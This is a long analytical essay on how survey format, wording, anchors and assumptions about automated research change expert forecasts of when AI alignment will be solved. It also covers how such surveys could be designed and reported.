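Some writers think it is a mistake to ask when alignment will be solved. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children, staying married and keeping peace between countries. People work at these things for as long as they last and don't expect a paper to solve them. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) similarly treats alignment as a task of government that continues while the AI system operates, and warns that the most dangerous drift will begin when people believe they have finished. If these writers are right, no single event will solve alignment, so any single date given for it comes from the wording of the question.

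The standard may also rise as AI improves. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A failure rate that seems acceptable in a system that drafts emails may be unacceptable in one that runs a power grid. A respondent who expects the standard to rise could predict steady improvement without ever giving a date for a solution.

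Großmann adds that the target changes, partly because people's values change and partly because AI systems may change them. He also asks how long anyone should wait before judging whether an action was aligned. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers might reasonably have considered the result aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging only by consequences could call the same action misaligned decades afterwards.

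This objection affects the mathematics of surveys as well as the definitions. A cumulative probability never falls over time, but the probability that a condition is still being maintained can. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 95% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. The chance that every generation so far has been aligned is 95% after one generation and about 49% after fourteen (0.95^14). Because this chance falls with time, it makes no sense to ask when it will reach 50%. A claim about "every later system" also could never be proved true, however many systems succeeded, though one failure could prove it false.

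The usual reply is to ask about narrower problems. Nobody can say when medicine will be finished, but the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as a repeated process, as the objectors do, and recommends that researchers work on its subproblems instead of treating it as a single problem. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* discusses milestones on the way to safe superintelligence, including AI systems that do alignment research and better ways to see inside AI. Großmann himself accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The date respondents give for such an objective still depends on its wording, but only because the wording determines which event they are predicting.

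Anthropic's record supports the reply in one case and the objection in another. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an automated system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence", and warned that progress on a research problem can be hard to predict. It announced that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026. The system had competed with the best human submissions on eight questions across three generations of safeguards. It won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking a day or two for each, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

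Deciding whether even this goal had been met required some judgement. Anthropic assessed its own success, and it compared the system with people only on safeguards against biological weapons, although the original goal also mentioned chemical ones. The goal also concerned misuse by people, not whether the AI itself behaves as intended. But someone who forecast in February that Anthropic would succeed by the end of the year could at least have found out whether the company thought it had.

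The alignment goal Anthropic set the same day was harder to score. It required the company, by 1 October 2026, to keep Claude's Constitution up to date, check training data against it and assess Claude's behaviour systematically. Later that month, Anthropic reported that it had done much of this but had tested its arguments less thoroughly than intended. It had also stopped routinely using one training-data check because it found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic then retired the goal while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. A forecaster who had given the goal a 70% chance of success could not have scored that forecast.

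The goals differed in form as well as subject. Anthropic could complete the jailbreak system by winning a comparison on a fixed set of questions, but most of the alignment goal consisted of practices it would have to keep up. Survey writers could avoid asking about a goal with no clear end point by choosing a result observable by a particular date, such as a year in which independent auditors find fewer than a stated number of serious violations.

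Milestones like this would still not give a date for alignment as a whole. Großmann argues that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, since individually aligned AI systems can cause harm when they interact with one another and with human institutions. Someone who estimated when five such milestones would all be complete would also have to judge how likely they are to be enough for alignment as a whole.

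## How answer format and anchors would move alignment dates

A survey could tell every respondent that alignment counts as solved once a named panel of researchers agrees that a method would make even high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reliably do what its developers intend. Respondents would then all be predicting the date of the same event, but their answers could still depend on the answer format and on the numbers they saw first.

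Surveys of AI researchers have compared the two formats for machine capabilities and subjective experience but not for alignment, so any figure for alignment is an inference. For human-level AI, the fixed-years format produced dates 1.4 to 2.3 times as far away as the fixed-probabilities format did. If the same ratios held for alignment, a 50% date 12 years away in the fixed-probabilities format would be about 17 to 28 years away in the fixed-years format. If the formats differed as little as they did for subjective experience, the 50% date would hardly move.

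### What could make the effect larger or smaller

Nobody has solved a problem comparable to alignment, so respondents can't base their estimates on how long such problems usually take. Even people who follow the field closely change their minds by large amounts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Someone whose view moves that far probably doesn't have a settled probability distribution for the solution date either, and is more likely to construct an answer from whatever the questionnaire provides.

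The end point is also vague, even with a fixed definition, because respondents have to guess what would convince the panel. The same article describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, yet the article's headline is that alignment is not solved. A respondent who can imagine both a lenient panel and a strict one can defend a wide range of dates, so the form can have more influence on which date they choose.

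If respondents see a real chance that alignment will never be solved, the gap between the formats should also widen, because that chance is harder to express as a date than as a low probability.

A short horizon might also reduce the effect, since doubling the time to a solution three years away adds only three years. This helps planners less when they need to know whether the solution will arrive before advanced AI. If both are three years away, doubling only the time to the solution changes their order just as it would if both were 30 years away. Forecasting experience might reduce the effect too. People who forecast often are used to turning a belief into a probability or a date, so their answers may agree better across formats. But most of their practice comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has shown that it carries over to problems that may stay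 open for decades.

### Which comes first

A laboratory dividing its research budget needs to know whether alignment will be solved before advanced AI arrives. The simplest way to estimate this from two 50% dates is to assume that both waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of the event in the next year stays the same until the event happens. An exponential waiting time with a median of m years has a rate of ln 2 ÷ m, which is about 6.9% a year for advanced AI at 10 years and about 5.8% for alignment at 12 years.

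If the two are independent, the chance that alignment comes first is its share of the combined rate, 5.8 ÷ (5.8 + 6.9), or 45%. The logarithms cancel, which leaves a formula that needs only the medians:

chance that alignment comes first = AI median ÷ (AI median + alignment median)

If alignment is 24 years away instead of 12, the chance falls to 10 ÷ 34, or 29%. The respondents hold the same beliefs in every row of the table, and the fixed-years format doubles the number of years until whichever date it is used for.

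| Format for the AI date | Format for the alignment date | AI median | Alignment median | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | Fixed-probabilities | 10 years | 12 years | 45% |
| Fixed-years | Fixed-years | 20 years | 24 years | 45% |
| Fixed-probabilities | Fixed-years | 10 years | 24 years | 29% |
| Fixed-years | Fixed-probabilities | 20 years | 12 years | 63% |

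When the format doubles both dates, the chance stays at 45%. Comparing dates collected in different formats could move it anywhere from 29% to 63% without any change in what people believe. This could easily happen, because the attendees of the 2026 summit on existential risk gave their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in the fixed-probabilities format. Anyone who compared those dates with fixed-years dates for alignment would be making the comparison in the third row.

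Using the same format for both questions helps only to the extent that it multiplies both dates by the same factor, and in ESPAI the factor varied between questions. If the fixed-years format doubled the AI date but multiplied the alignment date by only 1.25, the medians would be 20 years for AI and 15 for alignment, and the chance would be 57%.

Planners may also need time to put a solution into practice. With medians of 10 and 12 years, the chance that alignment comes at least three years before advanced AI is 37%. Doubling both medians raises this to 41%, because three years is a smaller part of a longer wait. Using the same format for both questions therefore keeps estimates of which event comes first more stable than estimates of the lead time.

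#### Checking the assumptions

The curve for Ines, the invented interpretability researcher, rises more slowly at first than an exponential curve. If both events had curves of her shape, medians of 10 and 12 years would give 43%, compared with 45% for exponential curves, and medians of 10 and 24 years would give 21%, compared with 29%. The shape therefore matters more when the medians are further apart.

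The forecasting platform Metaculus has asked directly whether a solution will come before AGI, which allows a rougher check. Its essay *AI safety and timelines* reports that in April 2022 users gave a 10% chance that someone would solve the "control problem" before the first AGI, which they expected by 2037. The control problem covers alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI system can do. With AGI 15 years away, the formula gives 10% only if the median date for a solution is 2157, 135 years away.

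In later forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median 1% chance of a solution before "weak" AGI. A page by the Metaculus user Haifisch lists this forecast next to a date of April 2028 for the first weakly general AI system. For the formula to give 1%, the solution would have to be 99 times as far away as the AI system, or nearly 400 years if the system were four years away. The mean forecast on the control-problem question was 4.5%, which would cut this to about 85 years.

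The forecasters probably didn't expect to wait four centuries. They may have doubted that anyone would ever solve the problem, or expected AGI to help solve it soon after arriving. The essay points out that a solution after AGI but before superintelligence would still count as "no". If the formula's assumptions are wrong, it can't convert an answer about the order of events into a solution date.

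The choice of AI milestone matters as well. In July 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with a range from 8 to 117 months. If weak AGI is 10 years away and alignment 12, adding 28 months to the AI date raises the chance that alignment comes first from 45% to about 51%, and adding 117 months raises it to about 62%. (Medians don't strictly add up, so these are approximations.)

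Alignment researchers have also answered a question about whether alignment will be solved before AGI, without giving dates. AE Studio, an organisation that works on alignment, surveyed about 125 of them and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", they generally rejected the view that current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. Someone who puts the chance at 45% could disagree with that view, and so could someone who puts it at 5%, so the result shows pessimism but doesn't provide a probability to use in planning.

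### When one date depends on the other

The two dates are probably not independent, but some kinds of dependence leave the result unchanged. If a new tool made both alignment research and AI development three times as fast, both yearly rates would triple. Alignment would keep the same share of the combined rate, so its chance of coming first would stay at 45%. The same is true if respondents don't know how fast research in general will go, as long as any surprise speeds up or slows down both fields by the same factor.

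Other kinds of dependence can overturn the result. A respondent might think that only advanced AI can solve alignment and that it will take two years to do so. Her medians could then be 10 years for advanced AI and 12 for alignment, but she would see no chance of alignment coming first. Carlsmith's definition has the same consequence because it requires superintelligent agents to exist first. Another respondent might expect governments to hold back advanced AI until alignment is solved, which would make alignment likely to come first unless the policy failed.

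The two curves alone put only loose limits on the chance that alignment is solved before advanced AI arrives. If both curves are exponential, with medians of 10 years for AI and 12 for alignment, that chance could be anything from 0% to about 93%, depending on how the dates are linked. The upper limit comes from the point where the curves are furthest apart, at about 16 years, when the chance that AI has arrived is 66.5% and the chance that alignment is solved is 59.8%. The chance that AI has arrived and alignment is still unsolved is therefore at least 6.7%, which leaves at most about 93% for alignment coming first.

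Even dates free of any framing effect could not narrow this range. A survey would have to ask whether alignment will be solved before AI arrives, or ask for the solution date under different assumptions about when AI arrives.

### A chance that nobody ever solves it

The exponential curve also assumes that somebody will eventually find a solution. Suppose a respondent gives an 80% chance that anyone ever does, and thinks a solution, if found, is as likely to come within 12 years as later. Her probability of a solution within t years is 0.8 × (1 − 2^(−t/12)), which reaches 50% after about 17 years instead of 12.

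| Chance that anyone ever solves it | 50% date | Chance of a solution before advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 years | 45% |
| 80% | 17 years | 36% |
| 60% | 31 years | 27% |
| 51% | 68 years | 23% |
| 40% | None | 18% |

The last column, the chance of a solution in time, assumes that advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, with a median of 10 years, and that the two dates are independent. This chance falls steadily as doubt grows, while the 50% date gets later at an increasing rate until there is no such date. The respondents at 60% and 51% differ by 37 years in their 50% dates, but by only four percentage points in the chance of a solution in time. A late or missing 50% date can therefore make a modest difference of opinion look very large to planners.

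#### What each format reveals about doubt

A second respondent is certain of an eventual solution and has an exponential curve with a median of 17 years. In the fixed-years format, the respondent at 80% answers 35%, 55% and 76% for 10, 20 and 50 years, and the second answers 33%, 56% and 87%. Only the 50-year answers differ noticeably, and even from the 76% we can't tell how likely the first respondent thinks "never" is, because the missing 24% also includes the chance of a solution after more than 50 years. A fitted gamma curve would treat the whole 24% as the chance of a late solution.

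In the fixed-probabilities format, the believer and the doubter both give a 10% date between two and three years away and a 50% date 17 years away. For the 90% date, the believer answers 56 years and the doubter can only answer "never". This shows her doubt more clearly, provided the form accepts the word. But her answers show only that she gives "never" a probability between 10% and 50%, and if she typed a large number instead of "never", it would hide her doubt completely.

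Averaging can also hide a disagreement about whether a solution is possible. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents give a 70% chance that anybody will ever solve alignment, the other 40 give 10%, and all 100 give a median of 12 years for a solution if one ever comes. The median answer to the 50% question is about 22 years, but the average of their curves levels off at 46% and so never reaches 50%. One analyst could report a 50% date 22 years away and another could report no such date, both from the same accurate answers.

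Answers to ESPAI's question about full automation of labor show how much a sceptical minority can delay the dates in an averaged forecast. In Adamczewski's comparison of methods, the averaged curve reaches a 20% probability in 2051 but 80% only in 2843. For both 2080 and 2100, he found one large group of respondents with fitted probabilities near zero and another with fitted probabilities near 100%. Opinion on alignment might divide the same way if some researchers think it is nearly solved and others think it is impossible.

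### A date for advanced AI given first

A survey about alignment will often ask about advanced AI first, because readers want to compare the two dates. The AI date could then become an anchor. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the wheel, the median estimates moved by about 36% of the difference between the starting numbers. If an AI date of 10 years moved an alignment date of 24 years by the same share of the gap between them, respondents would give about 19 years, and the calculated chance that alignment comes first would rise from 29% to 35%.

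An alignment date earlier than the AI date would move later, and one after the AI date would move earlier. In both cases the dates would end up closer together and the calculated chance would move towards 50%, so the survey would make the race look closer than respondents think it is.

The choice of AI question could matter as much as its position. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the 50% date was 18 years away for HLMI and 74 years away for full automation of labor. If these dates pulled later answers as strongly as the wheel did, people who had just given the first date would differ by about 20 years on the same alignment question from people who had just given the second. That estimate is probably too high for researchers with firm opinions, but even a quarter of it would be five years.

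The effect might also differ between formats. In the fixed-probability format, a respondent who has just typed "10 years" for a 50% chance of advanced AI might repeat the number of years when asked about alignment. In the fixed-years format, she has just typed "50%" beside "10 years", so she might repeat the probability instead. Both would pull the alignment curve towards the AI curve.

The AI question could also move alignment dates for reasons other than anchoring. It may remind respondents that advanced AI could speed up alignment research, which is a sensible reason to expect an earlier solution, or that stronger systems will be harder to align, which would move the date later. To separate these effects from anchoring, a survey could ask everyone about the same AI milestone but randomly assign them to give either the year in which it becomes 10% likely or the year in which it becomes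 90% likely. Both groups would think about the same event, so a later solution date in the 90% group would point to anchoring.

### Years taken from the timelines debate

In the fixed-years format, the organisers have to choose the years, and for alignment they may be tempted to pick ones that people are already arguing about. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* asks about superintelligence alignment by 30 June 2027, which matches the four-year target that OpenAI set in 2023. The 218 forecasters put the chance at 1%, so the date clearly didn't lead them to expect a solution soon. It is impossible to know whether the date raised their answers without a group that saw a different year.

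A survey in 2026 might ask for the chance of a solution by 2028, 2030 and 2035, years that appear often in forecasts of advanced AI. Ines, whose 50% date is 20 years away, would answer 1%, 5% and 18%. All three are far below 50%, so the 50% date published for her depends on the shape of the curve the analyst assumes. The gamma curve that describes her beliefs gives 20 years, while an exponential curve through her answer for 2035 gives 32.

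People tend to spread probability evenly across the ranges on a form, and this could then have a large effect. With three years on the form, equal shares would again mean answers of 25%, 50% and 75%. If Ines moved only a fifth of the way from her own answers towards these, she would type about 6%, 14% and 29%, and the exponential curve through the last answer would give 18 years instead of 32. Early years on the form could therefore offset part of the delay usually found in the fixed-years format, and the result might look reasonable only because two errors cancelled out.

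Using years that are prominent in the debate about AI timelines may also change what respondents think the question is asking. Someone who expects advanced AI around 2030 may read "by 2030" as "before advanced AI arrives" and answer whether alignment will be solved first, not when it will be solved.

AE Studio found that alignment researchers generally didn't expect AGI within five years but wrongly predicted that their colleagues did, so the debate isn't a reliable guide to what researchers believe either. A form that lists only the next few years could reinforce this mistake, and respondents who doubt their own judgement might move their answers towards what they think is the common view.

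### Who does the research

A question about when researchers will solve alignment usually leaves open whether AI systems will do the research. One respondent may assume that people will still do most of it, while another assumes that thousands of AI systems will soon take over.

Suppose a respondent's median estimate for solving alignment is 5 years if AI systems soon take over the research and 40 years if people keep doing it. If she considers the two cases equally likely, averaging her probability curves for them gives a 50% date of about 12 years. But she would answer 5 years if the question made her think only of automated research, and 40 if it made her think only of human research. Her 90% date would change even more, from 17 years if she considered only automation to 93 years if she considered both cases.

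Automating research would also make advanced AI arrive sooner. In the table, the median time until advanced AI is 4 years with automated research and 35 years without it, or about 10 years if both cases are equally likely. Within each case, the two waiting times are independent.

| Assumption about automated research | Alignment median | AI median | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
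| It happens soon, for both dates | 5 years | 4 years | 44% |
| It doesn't happen, for both dates | 40 years | 35 years | 47% |
| Either case is equally likely, for both dates | 12 years | 10 years | 46% |
| It happens soon for the alignment date only | 5 years | 35 years | 88% |
| It happens soon for the AI date only | 40 years | 4 years | 9% |

The first three rows barely differ, so a planner could use any of their assumptions as long as it applied to both dates. The last two rows are inconsistent because each pairs a date that assumes automated research with one that doesn't. They differ by 79 percentage points, more than twice the difference from mixing answer formats. These numbers are invented, and automation might help one field more than the other, but they show why the assumption about automation can matter more than the answer format.

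Telling respondents to assume automated research, or to rule it out, changes the meaning of the question. A framing effect arises when neither version mentions automation but some detail leads respondents to assume that research is or isn't automated. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes a proviso that "human scientific activity" continues undisrupted. In an alignment question, the word "human" might have this effect by suggesting that people do the research.

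#### How much alignment research AI systems now do

Respondents who assume that automated research is far away may be underestimating what it can already do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the test scores to improve the method. The best methods reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the model's other abilities, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

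All ten problems had public tests that could show whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with tasks such as scalable oversight, where people's judgement may be too poor to catch an automated researcher's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the results in August, also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and says the tests measure common failures. The experiment makes early automation more plausible for goals that a test can check than for a goal that a panel must judge.

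Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes three kinds of work: running experiments, conceptual work (such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it), and directly making a particular system more aligned. He thinks current AI is best suited to running experiments. He counts test design as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of empirical research. If a survey tells respondents to "assume that AI systems do alignment research", one respondent might therefore think the condition has already been met, while another might think it requires AI systems that can decide what alignment should mean.

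Forecasts of how quickly automation will speed up research also vary. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most described a path from coding assistants to systems that carry out whole research projects, but they disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies, so the mix of respondents could determine which assumption about the speed of progress is most common in a survey.

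In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI contributes enough to its own development to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. In their model, this requires each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though they think it has been rising. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic has since told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The two statements use different standards, so both could be true.

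*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop. Respondents can therefore reasonably disagree about what to assume about automation. Two people who agree on how hard alignment is could give dates 35 years apart because their assumptions about automation differ, and a survey won't show this unless it asks what they assumed.

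## Designing and reporting a survey of solution dates

Every survey of solution dates needs a format, wording and question order, so its organisers cannot avoid framing effects altogether. They can measure the effects by giving different versions to random groups. They can also try to reduce them, for example by defining the goal more clearly or helping respondents express what they believe. The evidence for measuring is much stronger. Random assignment revealed the gap between the formats in surveys of AI researchers, whereas psychologists have used questions about things like temperatures and football scores to test most ways of improving individual answers.

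### Different versions for random groups

If an alignment survey used only the fixed-probabilities format, the format would still influence the results, but nobody could tell by how much. Giving each format to a random half of the respondents lets the organisers measure the difference. But they then have two dates, each based on half as many people, and no evidence about which is better.

Each person in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) sees only one format, so nobody has to reconcile the different answers the formats produce. A survey could ask a small random group for the same date again in the other format, show them both answers and let them choose which to keep. Their choices would suggest which format better represents what people think, but not which is more accurate. Only their first answers should count in the comparison between formats, since people may repeat those answers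 to seem consistent.

Organisers can vary question wording and order in the same survey without needing more respondents for each comparison. They could ask a random half of respondents when advanced AI will arrive before asking when alignment will be solved, and ask the other half in the reverse order. A separate random draw could decide whether each respondent sees "scientific activity" or "human scientific activity" in the question. Changing the questions makes it harder to track opinion over time, but organisers can keep the old version for most respondents and give the new ones to a random minority. These experiments can measure only the effects of details that the organisers think to vary.

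### Definitions that people understand

Defining a milestone helps only if respondents read and understand the definition. At least one panelist misread the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) long question about three scenarios. According to titotal, FRI also excluded a question about students' use of AI from its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation".

Survey designers can easily check whether respondents understand the definition of "solved" by describing a possible outcome and asking whether it would count. People who answer wrongly can reread the definition before they give a date. Analysts should not simply remove them, because if one version of the survey confuses more people than another, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

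### Asking whether before asking when

People who doubt that anyone will ever solve a problem have trouble saying when a solution becomes 90% likely. A survey can first ask whether the problem will be solved and then when, assuming it is. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a survey of its expert panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

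The year 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panelists don't agree by 2100, so it is not a 50% date in the sense used for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Someone who held all these median beliefs would put the overall chance at 40% (80% × 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057. FRI summarises the result as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean an even chance by that year.

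The split would probably matter more for alignment, where there may be more doubt. In the earlier example, one respondent gave a 60% chance that anyone would ever solve alignment and the other gave 51%, and their 50% dates were 37 years apart. In a two-step survey, they would give the same percentages for the first question and both would answer 12 years to the second, which would show how little they disagree.

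Asking in two steps does not remove other framing effects. The year 2100 in the first question could influence answers, as any other printed year could. "Before 2100" also excludes later dates that "ever" would include, so a respondent who expects AGI in 2120 has to count that as a failure. The second question then covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, which makes the forecast date earlier. To measure how much the split itself changes forecasts, a survey would need to randomly assign some respondents to answer in one step.

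#### Letting a panel decide

FRI's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Checking this for every occupation would take a great deal of work, so the forecast is judged by whether most panelists agree that a system has met the definition.

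A vote has a clear result, so FRI can score the forecasts even if people still argue about whether AGI exists. Ezra Karger of FRI gave another reason to ask about a vote when he defended the earlier question about three scenarios. titotal quotes his example of Bob, who will stubbornly call progress "rapid" whatever happens, but whose prediction of what his peers will say may still be useful. The AGI question also improves on the earlier one by asking for the chance of a majority instead of the share of votes, so the answer is a probability.

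But respondents now have to predict the panel as well as the technology. In one of titotal's examples, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not progress is rapid. She should then give a 28% chance (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1) that the panel chooses "rapid". If she gave rapid progress an 80% chance instead, she should answer 74%. If she also expects the panelists to take three years to be convinced, her dates should all be three years later. For a forecast that runs to 2100, she has to guess the opinions of people who have not yet joined the panel.

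The organisers of an alignment survey could follow titotal's advice to ask about both the method and the panel's judgement of it. They could ask for the chance that a method will work by 2040, the chance that a panel will agree that it works, and the chance that the panel would agree if it did work. If they asked only about the panel, an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel but is unsure about alignment, or from someone who expects the panel to vote at random.

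### Asking for the whole distribution

A survey can also divide the future into ranges and ask respondents to split 100% among them according to how likely they think each is. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested this method with 103 Pittsburgh residents, who forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three ways. They gave an interval that they were 90% sure would contain the temperature. They separately gave a low value, with a 5% chance that the temperature would be below it, and a high value, with a 5% chance that it would be above it. They also split 100% among nine temperature ranges. The true temperature fell inside 74% of the intervals from either of the first two methods, and inside 88% of the 90% intervals that the researchers calculated from the ranges.

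In a second experiment, with 116 people, intervals calculated from ranges contained the temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for intervals that people gave directly. Haran and colleagues also varied the number and width of the ranges. This changed the width of the calculated intervals but made no significant difference to how often they contained the temperature. The ranges did not bring the middle of people's intervals significantly closer to the truth in either experiment. The method may therefore help with intervals that are too narrow, but it probably wouldn't show whether 2040 or 2057 is the better 50% date for HLMI.

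Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, question whether assigning probabilities to ranges of outcomes makes people less overconfident. They suspected that people put some probability in every range because the form seems to require it. In ten experiments, online participants predicted American football results or other people's preferences. Some first assigned probabilities to ranges of outcomes, and then everyone rated their confidence in the same way. Assigning probabilities usually made people slightly more confident, although they were already overconfident.

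The reason seems to be that most people put most of the probability near their best guess, which convinced them they had been right. In the last two experiments, some participants first marked which ranges they considered possible. More than 60% of them then gave some probability to a range they had not marked. Hu and Simmons did not study experts and leave open whether experts would react the same way.

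The two sets of results are compatible because a form with ranges can produce wider intervals that contain the truth more often, even if respondents feel more certain than before. Analysts might still prefer the wider intervals, but if the form caused part of the extra width, a different form would add a different amount.

How people enter the distribution also affects the result. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, found that people gave more accurate answers by drawing a histogram than by stating values for given probabilities. Drawing also seemed to reduce the influence of irrelevant details of presentation, so it is promising for surveys of solution dates. In *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*, Hu and Simmons (2024) found across ten studies with 14,553 people that participants gave more accurate distributions with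 a tool called Distribution Builder than with sliders.

In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan found that the fewest participants dropped out when they could click and drag the distribution into shape. They also used this tool to collect forecasts of New York's temperature in 2022 and 2042, and the curves were smoother. *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* compares five methods and reports that one Manski proposed in 2009 works well.

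Unlike a form for temperatures, a form for solution dates would also need a "never" option. The ranges on a form can pull people towards giving each range an equal share of the probability, so the organisers should show different ranges to different random groups.

#### Showing respondents their own curve

A survey could instead keep the usual three questions, draw the curve that the answers imply, and let respondents change it. Seeing the curve would help them notice typing errors and misunderstandings, such as giving the chance for each period instead of the cumulative chance.

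It would also let people check their beliefs in the other format. Someone who had typed probabilities would see her 50% date, and someone who had typed years would see his chance of a solution within 20 years. If the gap between the formats shrank after people revised their answers, part of it must have come from answers they didn't want to defend. None of these experiments tested that, and the results of Hu and Simmons suggest that a neat curve might persuade people that their first answer was right. The organisers should therefore keep both the original and revised answers.

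### One date, several dates or none

When different versions of a survey question produce different dates, researchers must decide which results to publish. Adamczewski combines both answer formats and both wordings from ESPAI's 2023 round, HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), into a single estimate of a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Adamczewski argues that the two wordings should in principle get the same forecast, and that readers will remember only one number whatever the organisers do. Among the citing articles he found that gave a date, most gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A merged estimate makes it harder for writers to pick the date that suits them. He says he is only moderately confident that merging the wordings is an improvement.

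ESPAI's organisers merge the two question formats but report HLMI and FAOL separately. Respondents give points on the same curve in both formats, so it makes sense to fit one curve to all their answers. The HLMI and FAOL wordings, however, may describe different events, in which case a merged date wouldn't apply to either. Reporting them separately also makes the 69-year gap between them easy to see. Adamczewski replies that anyone who opposes merging HLMI and FAOL should keep the formats separate too. This is a good reply to people who object only because the answers conflict, but it doesn't address the possible difference in meaning.

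The third view, which Adamczewski attributes to purists, is that opinion that depends so much on wording is undefined, so there is no true date for the survey to find. His own method gives this view some support. More people answered about HLMI than about FAOL, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both wordings equal weight. Different weights would have produced a different date, and nothing in the respondents' beliefs shows which weights are right.

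AI Impacts' practical answer is that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. Some results also hold for every wording. AI Impacts has asked about human extinction and similarly bad outcomes from AI in four different ways, and the median answer in 2023 was always 5% or 10%. An alignment survey might similarly find that respondents to every version gave less than a 50% chance of a solution within ten years, even if the 50% dates were decades apart. The organisers could publish that result without settling the dispute about merging.

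#### Medians and means

Adamczewski's curve, which merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%. The organisers' curve for HLMI takes 79 years, from 2031 to 2110, and their curve for FAOL takes 792 years. Merging the answers should increase the disagreement and flatten the curve, but his is steeper than both of theirs, mainly because he takes the median probability for each year and they take the mean. To show the disagreement that the median doesn't show, he also reports the middle half of the forecasts, which ranges from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

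Medians can also change suddenly when opinion is divided. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents give a 5% chance of a solution by 2050 and the other 40 give 90%. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%. If 11 people moved from the first group to the second, the mean would rise to 48%, but the median would jump to 90%. Merging responses to two wordings can produce a split like this, and the weight given to each wording then determines which side the median falls on.

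Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether he combines years or probabilities, but he has very low confidence that it is better than the mean. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which responds more strongly to extreme answers. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. He could not use it because a single answer of 0% or 100% would determine the result.

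A report could first publish the result for each version of the question, then a merged estimate with its weights and type of average. Adamczewski advises against publishing only the 50% date. He prefers to give the 20% and 80% dates, which at least show readers that the forecast is uncertain.

### How many respondents a survey needs

The 2023 HLMI answers can be used to estimate roughly how many people a survey needs to detect a framing effect. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median 50% date was 20 years away, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. Natural logarithms are easiest to work with because doubling the number of years always adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its logarithm. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the middle 70% spans 2.07 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is ln(50 ÷ 7) ÷ 2.07, or 0.95.

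Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The standard formula for comparing two groups gives

respondents per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 ÷ 0.69)² ≈ 30

This is the best case, as the table shows.

| What the survey has to detect | Respondents per version |
|---|---|
| Dates twice as far away, with answers spread as for HLMI | 30 |
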